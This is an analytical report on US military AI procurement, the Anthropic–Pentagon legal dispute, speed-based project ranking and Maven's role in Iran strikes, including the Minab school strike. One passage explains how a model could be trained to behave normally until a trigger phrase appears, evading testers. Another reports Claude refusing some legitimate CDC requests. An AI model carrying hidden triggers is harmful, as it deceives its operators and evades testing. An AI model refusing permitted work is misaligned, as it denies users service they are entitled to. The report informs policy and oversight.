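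Of 18 weapon projects that GAO examined, ten planned to switch from flexible agreements to standard contracts for production, partly to see the supplier's costs more clearly. Pentagon officials can award the production work without another competition if they chose the supplier competitively for the prototype. Their best chance to demand data and test results is therefore before the prototype begins, while other companies are still competing for the work.

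The Pentagon also doesn't know how often these prototypes lead to follow-on work. It counted $2 billion of production under other transaction agreements in 2024, but it doesn't track the standard contracts that result from prototypes, so officials deciding whether to put more money into these agreements can't tell how well they work.

### Why suppliers want to disclose less

Companies have good reasons to protect their designs. A firm that has spent its own money on a model could lose its advantage if the Pentagon passed the code to a competitor. Every copy also gives foreign spies another place to steal the code from. Companies told GAO that worries about intellectual property, slow contracts and the government's special accounting rules made the Pentagon an unattractive customer. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion in 2024, so the leading developers can afford to turn a demanding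 customer away.

Buying quickly also has value. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, by which time the AI they wanted may be out of date. An official at the government's central purchasing agency compared today's AI market to the early search engine market, and warned against committing to a product like AltaVista just before one like Google appears.

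A buyer can even learn more under flexible contracts, if officials use them to compare products. Maven's managers gave small contracts to several companies and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. If three detectors search the same 1,000 images, the Pentagon can learn which misses the fewest launchers without seeing anyone's source code. This benefit depends on having several serious competitors, though, and Toh and Ayoub find that the Pentagon is increasingly concentrating its AI spending on a handful of companies.

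The suppliers' argument for secrecy is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Source code and training methods could help a rival build the same product. A table of error rates by weather and terrain would help a rival far less, so a supplier that withholds one is protecting its sales more than its design. Such a table is most of what commanders and budget officials need.

### Unanswered questions and vague requirements

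The Pentagon may not get an answer even when it asks suppliers about their systems. The Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with Silicon Valley, found in a 2022 review that suppliers had left basic details off its questionnaires and that the Pentagon lacked the staff to check them. A supplier may leave a blank because it is hiding something or because it doesn't know the answer either, and someone with technical knowledge has to ask which.

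GAO found the same shortage of experts four years later. Its April 2026 report examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases by the Pentagon, and 44 related contracts and agreements. The sample is too small to represent all federal AI purchases, but officials at all four agencies said they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. Without such specialists, buyers struggle to write requirements, compare bids or judge whether a delivered model is any good.

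Trade secrecy was only part of the problem with Maven, because the Pentagon had not decided what it wanted to know. It first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials later told GAO that this left them unable to hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliverables. If a contract sets no minimum detection rate, a company can deliver a detector that misses a third of all launchers without breaching it. Maven's managers have since written more specific terms on data rights and are adding performance requirements to the next contracts.

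Government also loses what it learns about the AI it buys. FEMA staff noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, but they never wrote this down for colleagues who might use the same contract. None of the four agencies, including the Pentagon, systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. In 2022 the Pentagon told its AI office to develop a toolkit with standard clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, but it was still unfinished in September 2025. The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendation that it start recording what it learns.

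The cost of AI can be just as hard to see. Army officials described proposals to charge about $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI that helps a new infantry vehicle find targets. Licences for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army was able to refuse because it learned the price before it depended on the product.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

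In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, became a public fight about who may limit a military AI system. The fullest account, based mainly on undisputed facts, is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

The Pentagon had used a special government version of Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing Claude's addition to the GenAI.mil portal, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use"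 clause in every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon argues that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, adds that a supplier's control over lawful uses makes operations uncertain. This concern is serious because a commander can't sensibly plan around a tool that might be unavailable when needed.

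Anthropic based its case partly on its knowledge of its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the company had based the limits on its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and was not second-guessing military expertise. He said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

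The two sides were partly answering different questions. A use can be lawful in general even if a particular model is bad at it, so an "any lawful use" clause leaves the buyer to discover which uses the model is fit for. But if Claude makes too many errors to control weapons, commanders would learn more from test results than from a ban, and later results would show when the ban was out of date. Better test results wouldn't answer Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, because that objection gets stronger as models become more capable.

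On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use a Cold War production law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

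### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the designations in California and Washington. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage or subversion. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon remained free to choose a different supplier.

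The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation.

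On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts.

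The different laws explain much of the contrast, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements. The Washington majority attributed the action to the contract dispute and pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy by the company.

For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the federal court's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing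 Bid*, 2026).

### Who could see and control Claude?

The lawsuits made public an unusually detailed description of how a company's model runs on military systems. Much of it comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives, which the government didn't rebut in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| How Claude was trained | Knows | Knows what Anthropic tells it |
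| Tests before deployment | Answers questions and requests | Runs them, along with cloud companies |
| What users ask Claude | Can't see | Can see |
| Changing or switching off a deployed model | Can't | Decides which version to run and when to remove it |
| Limits on use | Can write them into a contract but can't enforce them technically | Can refuse to sign |

Anthropic knew most about why Claude might fail, but the Pentagon, not Anthropic, could see it fail in service. An unnamed Anthropic executive, commenting to another software supplier, questioned Claude's use in one military operation. The Pentagon treated this as a sign of hostility, although the court record doesn't show what the concern was and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

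The Pentagon also misunderstood what it had bought. A deployed model stays fixed, and Anthropic can only offer a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. But in the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Judge Lin called this a "core misunderstanding", and the government stopped relying on the claim. By then the Pentagon had been using the government version of Claude for a year.

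The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. In principle, a company could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and testers who never typed that phrase would see nothing wrong. Training can also surprise customers in less sinister ways. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control found that its commercial version of Claude was refusing some legitimate requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this.

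But the government offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Anthropic therefore removes a supplier that the Pentagon distrusts without making the next supplier's model any easier to inspect. The Pentagon also aims to field new models within 30 days of their release, which leaves testers little time to look for hidden behaviour.

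The Washington ruling could affect what other suppliers tell the Pentagon. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as taking "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". National Law Review warns that this definition could cover any company able to send out software updates or cut off a customer who hasn't paid. A supplier that knows its model is unsafe for some purpose may then hesitate to insist on a restriction. It can still give a warning without demanding a ban, and the majority said that the ruling did not penalise speech. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that his other suppliers "never raised" such concerns, and companies that want his contracts may conclude that it is safer not to raise them.

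### What outside auditors would add

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

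An audit of internal controls could show a military buyer whether a company tests each model before release, records its changes and protects its models from theft or tampering. This would help address the fear of a poisoned update, because an auditor inside the company could check who can alter a model and whether anyone reviews the changes. Pentagon testers can't see this from the finished product.

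The same audit wouldn't reveal how often a model mistakes a bus for a launcher, or how it performs once another company has built it into a targeting system. Auditors without clearances couldn't examine classified uses. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would receive the full reports or only an assurance that an audit took place. The companies will choose their own auditors. Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, is not among the six.

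## What happens when speed decides which projects come first?

Since January 2026 the Pentagon has ranked its AI projects largely by how quickly they reach users and how much people use them. Both are easy to measure in a new project, but measuring how often a tool is wrong requires testing. More than a million Pentagon staff now use AI, but such a ranking can favour a popular tool that wastes time over a less popular one that saves it. In the war with Iran, fast targeting software drew on intelligence that was years out of date, and US missiles destroyed a school that the target database still listed as a naval site.

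### How the January strategy ranks projects

The Department of War (2026) issued the strategy on 9 January as a six-page memo from Hegseth to senior leaders. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" come first, each with a single leader who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow soon after. The CDAO ranks these later projects "by speed and impact", along with work on autonomy and other critical technologies and some initiatives in a classified annex.

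Hegseth told the CDAO to measure how fast the seven projects deploy their tools and how long their operating cycles take. He also asked for measures of usage and "mission impact", which are to be the main basis for deciding which AI efforts to fund and which to drop. He did not define mission impact. Software can count users, but to measure impact someone must decide what a tool was supposed to improve and check whether the tool improved it. If nobody has done this before a funding decision is due, officials will have only the figures for speed and usage.

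Several other rules reward speed. The CDAO must arrange for new commercial AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and meeting this deadline is a primary criterion for buying a model. Officials who refuse a CDAO request for data have seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a funding review, which gives planners a reason to include AI whether or not it helps.

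A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. In principle, that could include most of the Pentagon's own AI policies, such as the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09, but not the realistic testing that Congress requires for major weapons. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". He may mean fixing whatever delays tests, such as a shortage of testers, or dropping tests that delay a project. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks", which fits either reading. Officials would have better information for ranking projects if tests were faster, but worse information if there were fewer of them.

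Outsiders don't know which projects the classified annex contains, so they can't tell whether the public list includes the Pentagon's real priorities.

### What the seven projects have delivered

CDAO's *Organization*, the office's own account of its work, lists results for three of the seven projects.

| Project | Purpose | Results the CDAO lists |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Drone capabilities went from development to use by trained operators in 90 days |
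| Agent Network | AI agents that help to plan campaigns and carry out strikes | Launched with the Indo-Pacific Command; first targeting agents due within a year |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations of combat against enemies with AI | None |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | None |
| Project Grant | Deterrence through changing pressure on an opponent instead of fixed deployments | None |
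| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all three million staff | One million users and nearly 40 million prompts |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for building AI agents that do office work | None |

Users were supposed to demonstrate all seven projects by early July. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. This criticism is fair for four of the projects but too sweeping for Swarm Forge, Agent Network and GenAI.mil. Even for Swarm Forge, though, the CDAO describes how fast the drones arrived but not how well they worked.

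The figures for office tools have the same limitation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May that the number of AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year, an increase of 1,775%, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). The percentage is high mainly because the starting figure was low. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) points out that adoption was still under 50%. GenAI.mil's 40 million prompts average about 40 per user since the portal opened in December 2025, so many of those counted may have tried it a few times and stopped. None of these figures measures how often the answers were right.

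In November 2026, Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "earned its place" by relieving analysts of a great deal of manual work. But he thought that suppliers had continually overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which he said "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Damchik gave no error rates. Still, a ranking by speed would not reflect the difference he described, because the Pentagon can install both kinds of software equally quickly.

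### The case for moving quickly

Hegseth's main argument is that military AI is a race and that "speed wins". GAO, which has criticised how the Pentagon manages AI, agrees that America's rivals are investing heavily in it. An armed force that takes ten years to buy software could face an enemy whose tools are several generations ahead.

The Pentagon's record makes this a reasonable fear. As head of GAO, Gene Dodaro called the department "alarmingly slow" at delivering new weapons, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: DoD Backing of ‘Innovation’ and Fast Fielding Yet to Pay Dividends*. Another GAO review found that the Air Force had approved only seven of about 80 certification plans for the next presidential aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2026). The program's managers nevertheless said their biggest risk was too little time for testing. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the January strategy,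 think the Pentagon should have removed many of its internal barriers to AI long ago.

People also learn from using software. Laboratory testers can't anticipate everything soldiers will ask of it. Engineers can correct a program in days, whereas a flaw in an aircraft may take years to fix. Hegseth wants small teams to give operators tools, gather their reactions and release improvements faster than an enemy can adapt.

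Delay can cause errors too. Suppose staff ask an old model 100,000 questions a month and 8% of its answers are wrong, while a new model would get 4% wrong. Each month the Pentagon spends testing the new model leaves staff with 4,000 extra wrong answers. This is probably the best argument for updating models quickly, but it depends on knowing that the new model is better at the work in question, and that requires testing.

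Hegseth goes further, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't explain the phrase. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, but in a government memo it could also mean agreement between departments. If he means the technical sense, the claim is too general to be right for every project. A model that misinterprets a request for a draft letter wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but one that misinterprets which targets a commander wants to avoid could kill people. A month's delay would often be worth accepting to prevent that.

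Another weakness of the race argument is that heavy investment by rivals doesn't show how good their systems are or how many of them work. Being first to install a model also brings little lasting advantage if a better one arrives a few months later. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how widely an armed force can integrate a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. Wide integration requires trained people, computers and sensible procedures, which don't come with a new model. Cyber defence might be an exception, because an enemy with a newer model could find a weakness within days.

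### Are trustworthy systems adopted faster?

GAO treats speed and care as compatible, saying that the Pentagon should develop AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it". ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's warning that neglecting this work could slow the fielding of AI. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of CSET similarly says that responsible AI should be considered the same as "operationally effective AI", and that testing helps operators learn what a system does well and where it fails.

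Kane and Chaudhry predict that if the Pentagon rushes out a model without finding its weaknesses, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it. Experiments on soldiers give this prediction some support. Israeli military personnel were reluctant to follow a targeting system's recommendations, and West Point cadets relied more on a source described as extensively tested.

But people also adopt systems quickly without seeing their error rates. Maven's users doubled in about eight months, most of them during a war, although the Pentagon published nothing on how often it was wrong. Harper reports that a senior official said at a conference in September that everybody wanted the software once they saw its power. Users may have had private evidence that it worked, or they may have been impressed by a demonstration. GAO's claim is therefore more convincing about whether people keep using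 a tool, and use it well, than about how quickly they start using it.

The 30-day target for new models makes it particularly hard to test them properly. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon expanded the number of leading AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026, but did not increase its evaluation staff and facilities to match. If each supplier released a new model every three months, testers would receive 32 a year, or one about every 11 days. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 repeats the 30-day target. It also calls for reliable and controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it does not name an office to ensure this or direct money to the work.

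In HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, leading models invented facts in 27% to 85% of short answers. Suppliers have since replaced those models, so the figures are weak evidence about the ones the Pentagon uses now. The Pentagon's own testing faces the same problem, because a careful evaluation that takes a year may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Testers need methods that they can repeat quickly, such as a fixed set of military tasks that the supplier has never seen.

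Traditional testing is also struggling to keep up. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for weapons of all kinds, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

### A popular tool that wastes time

Usage can mislead officials choosing between projects. In an invented example, tools A and B each save 10 minutes per use. When either gives a wrong output, staff spend 4 hours finding the mistake and redoing the work that relied on it.

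| Per day | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000 | 400 |
| Time saved | 167 hours | 67 hours |
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 5% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 4 |
| Time spent on repairs | 200 hours | 16 hours |
| Net result | 33 hours lost | 51 hours gained |

Usage ranks A first, even though B has the greater net benefit. If each use saves s minutes, a share e of outputs are wrong and each repair takes r minutes, then n uses save n(s − er) minutes. Adding users multiplies the result, so it can't turn a loss into a gain. With these numbers, a tool saves time overall only if it is wrong less than 10/240 of the time, or about 4.2%. Doubling A's users would make it look even more successful but would double the daily loss to 67 hours.

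Users might not notice, because A saves them time on 19 occasions out of 20 and the repairs may fall on another office. Usage still gives officials some evidence of a tool's value, since people tend to abandon a tool that obviously wastes their own time. But that evidence is weaker when leaders have ordered people to use AI or when their funding depends on using it.

Testers could discover the problem by checking a random sample of 200 outputs from each tool. They would find about ten errors from A and two from B, which would usually be enough to tell the tools apart. At 10 minutes per check, this would take 67 hours, or as much time as A wastes in two days. Testing for rare but deadly errors takes much more work, but many office tools don't need it. Officials could then fix A before promoting it. If engineers cut its error rate from 5% to 2%, A would gain 87 hours a day and should then be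 ranked first.

The choice matters more when projects compete for the same equipment. According to Harper, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said at the September conference that secure computing power is one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. B can't use a secure computer while it is running A.

### How fast US forces struck Iran

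The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth issued the strategy, so US forces fought with tools the Pentagon had built before the strategy. Even so, the operation, called Epic Fury, is the largest example so far of AI speeding up combat.

Maven found targets, proposed weapons for them, identified which unit was best placed to strike each one and suggested how it should attack. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's head, described these functions in March. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), summarising the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Claude also drafted legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow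 over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). If lawyers worked from these drafts, they would have needed to check the underlying evidence as well as the legal reasoning.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry calculate that this was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how well Maven was performing.

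The public does not even know for certain which AI model US forces used. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports a sworn statement from June in which Stanley said that Maven had helped deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and credited a version of xAI's Grok. News outlets had credited Claude. US forces may have used both, but Stanley was also defending xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres, which gave him a reason to emphasise Grok. An investigator examining a particular strike would need records showing which model produced which recommendation.

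The number of targets was a poor guide to the course of the war. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had said his forces had mostly exhausted their target list. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

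This doesn't prove that slower targeting would have worked better, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their developers programmed them to do. But if the CDAO measured "mission impact" by targets struck, Maven would have received an excellent score throughout. According to Harper, Stanley himself said in September that the Pentagon is "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. Logistics software takes longer to build and produces less impressive early figures, so a ranking by speed would tend to leave it until later.

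### What review did people give the targets?

Military planners normally choose fixed targets such as naval bases long before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Centcom keeps a target list compiled over decades, which military lawyers examine. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would normally recheck the target. If they noticed an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

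Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but the AI system Maven reduced much of the work to several minutes, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Analysts, lawyers and commanders still had roles in approving targets, but the officials did not disclose how long these reviewers spent on each one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a separate check of the intelligence behind each target is optional. It is unclear whether Centcom carried out this check for the first day's targets.

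The Pentagon had also cut the teams that help commanders avoid harming civilians. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Over two 12-hour days, ten people reviewing 1,000 targets could have spent about 14 minutes on each, but one person would have had less than a minute and a half. But commanders did not involve the team in planning. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

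### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound, and the US target database still classified the building as part of the base. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings.

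An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that databases flagged some of the intelligence on Iranian targets as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these flags for "expediency" at the start of the war.

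Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI, and they are probably right about how the error began. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that image-recognition software mistook a school for a naval base. People had recorded the site years earlier, and a modern AI system might have caught the mistake by comparing recent images or searching the internet.

AI could still have contributed to the strike. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. These accounts can both be true, because the software may have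 worked as designed while staff checked less themselves, believing it would catch such problems.

To avoid that mistake, users needed to know that Maven did not check whether its intelligence was current, but they did not need to understand the AI's reasoning. Trainers could have demonstrated this limitation before the war by putting outdated entries into a practice target list and seeing whether anyone caught them. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some. This is an example of learning from use, but the feature won't help if commanders bypass its warnings as they bypassed the earlier ones.

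The target database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. According to The Decoder, GAO identified problems with it in 2020, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Connecting old databases is slow and attracts few new users, so it would rank poorly on speed and usage even though it might have saved the school. The January strategy still leaves room for such work, since Hegseth also ordered every part of the Pentagon to catalogue its data and share them more widely. That order could help bring to light information like the analyst's forgotten remark.

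### Could an inquiry establish AI's part in the error?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. To answer, investigators would need to know when the site entered Maven, how highly the software ranked it, which warnings appeared on the screen and what each reviewer did next. If Centcom kept the data and the software version, they could generate the list again with the 2019 remark included and see whether the school was still a recommended target. They would also need to interview people, because logs cannot show that an officer assumed someone else had checked.

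The Pentagon's investigation seems to have addressed some of this, since officials involved in it describe an overreliance on AI. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it, and the general submitted a report in April. But Centcom kept the report and restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. Cohen's sources say this denied other commanders information that could have helped them avoid similar mistakes while strikes continued.

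Cohen also reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said the investigation was meant to replace that review and Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years. Another source suspected "damage control". A similar review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the head of the agency that produced it later lost his job. Whatever the reason for the missing review, intelligence officers had learned that an unwelcome assessment could hurt their careers.

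United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. That conclusion holds whether people or software made the mistake, so it doesn't show what part AI played. Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible.

The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November. In October, officials said privately that they intended to wait until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing the investigation, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its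 release. But the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, and the 30 days in the House version would not begin until the Pentagon says the investigation is over.

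## How do budgets shape which AI projects are funded?

A defence secretary can make an AI project a priority with a single memo, but a new project can wait almost two years for regular funding. During that time the military services and Congress can each change the priorities. For 2027 the administration tried to get most of its money for drones and AI infrastructure without going through the committees that normally examine defence spending line by line. By early December 2026 Congress hadn't approved the money.

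### From a proposal to a budget line

GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) describes the four stages that Pentagon money normally goes through. Suppose an Army laboratory wants to develop the launcher detector.

1. Planning: Pentagon leaders set out threats and priorities. If they mention mobile missiles, the laboratory has a reason to propose the detector.
2. Programming: The laboratory enters the detector and its cost in the Army's spending plan, where it competes with everything else the Army wants.
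3. Budgeting: The Army turns the plan into a request, the president sends Congress a combined budget, and Congress decides how much to provide.
4. Execution: The laboratory receives the money and starts work.

If Congress hasn't passed a new budget when the fiscal year begins on 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that extends the previous year's funding. These resolutions normally forbid new projects, so a new AI project can be delayed even if nobody in Congress opposes it. In fiscal 2025 the armed forces spent an entire year under stopgaps for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

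A supplier that releases a new model every three months will release eight in the two years between the laboratory's proposal and its first payment. Pentagon officials have asked for more freedom to start projects, but GAO points out that the slow process also gives Congress the information it needs for oversight. The Army could request money for the task of finding launchers and choose the model later, but Congress would then know less about what it was funding.

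### Where projects stall

Once a prototype works, an armed service still has to pay for copies, training and repairs. People in the defence industry call the gap between a prototype and regular funding the "valley of death". If the detector finishes its trials just after the Army has settled its next budget, its maker may get no orders for a year or more, which could bankrupt a small firm.

The Pentagon's APFIT programme buys the first production units of finished products, such as mine-detecting sensors for unmanned vessels, while they await funding through the regular budget process. Only small businesses and companies with no more than $500 million in defence contracts qualify. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* lists over $1.7 billion for APFIT and the Defense Innovation Unit together.

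Most prototypes appear to move into a military service's regular programme. GAO reports that 42 of 50 projects did so in fiscal 2023 across three prototyping programmes run by the Pentagon's technology chief. In 2024, 11 of 14 did so in the two programmes with results. But these figures cover all kinds of technology, not only AI. In the largest programme, the services typically pay at least half the cost, so the projects tend to be ones they already want. The figures also don't show how many units the services later bought or how well those units worked.

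The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, one of the three programmes, shows why a service might resist. Navy officials complained that the technology chief's office chose projects that didn't always fit the Navy's priorities. Army officials had thought the programme was "free money" until they learned that the Pentagon would cut their research budget to offset it. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed cancelling the programme.

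Software that helps several services at once is especially hard to fund. Suppose a shared targeting tool costs $90 million and is worth $40 million to each of three services. Together they would gain $30 million by buying it, but no service would buy it alone. The Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders from different services a common, up-to-date picture of targets, had a similar problem. It was unclear which service should lead the project, so the technology chief's office built the prototype with the Indo-Pacific Command. The Air Force is now taking it over.

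Project Maven took nine years to move from prototype to regularly funded programme. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it originally budgeted.

### Do the services share the technology chief's priorities?

Emil Michael, the technology chief, is the under secretary who oversees the CDAO. His office can rank AI projects by speed and usage, but the services prepare their own research budgets. GAO concluded in February 2026 that the services risk pursuing technologies that don't match the department's priorities, and that Michael's office has limited means to change this.

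GAO compared the services' strategies with the department's 2023 science and technology strategy. The Air Force had not updated its own since 2019. The Navy's did not mention fighting alongside the other services. The Army's 2024 strategy did not discuss fielding new capabilities "at speed and scale", a goal Hegseth has since put at the centre of AI policy.

Michael's staff generally have less than two weeks to review the services' research budgets, and they see only the main totals. One official estimated that the office's surveys capture 70% to 80% of the services' technology projects. At that rate, if the surveys listed 300 projects, the services would be running between 375 and 429.

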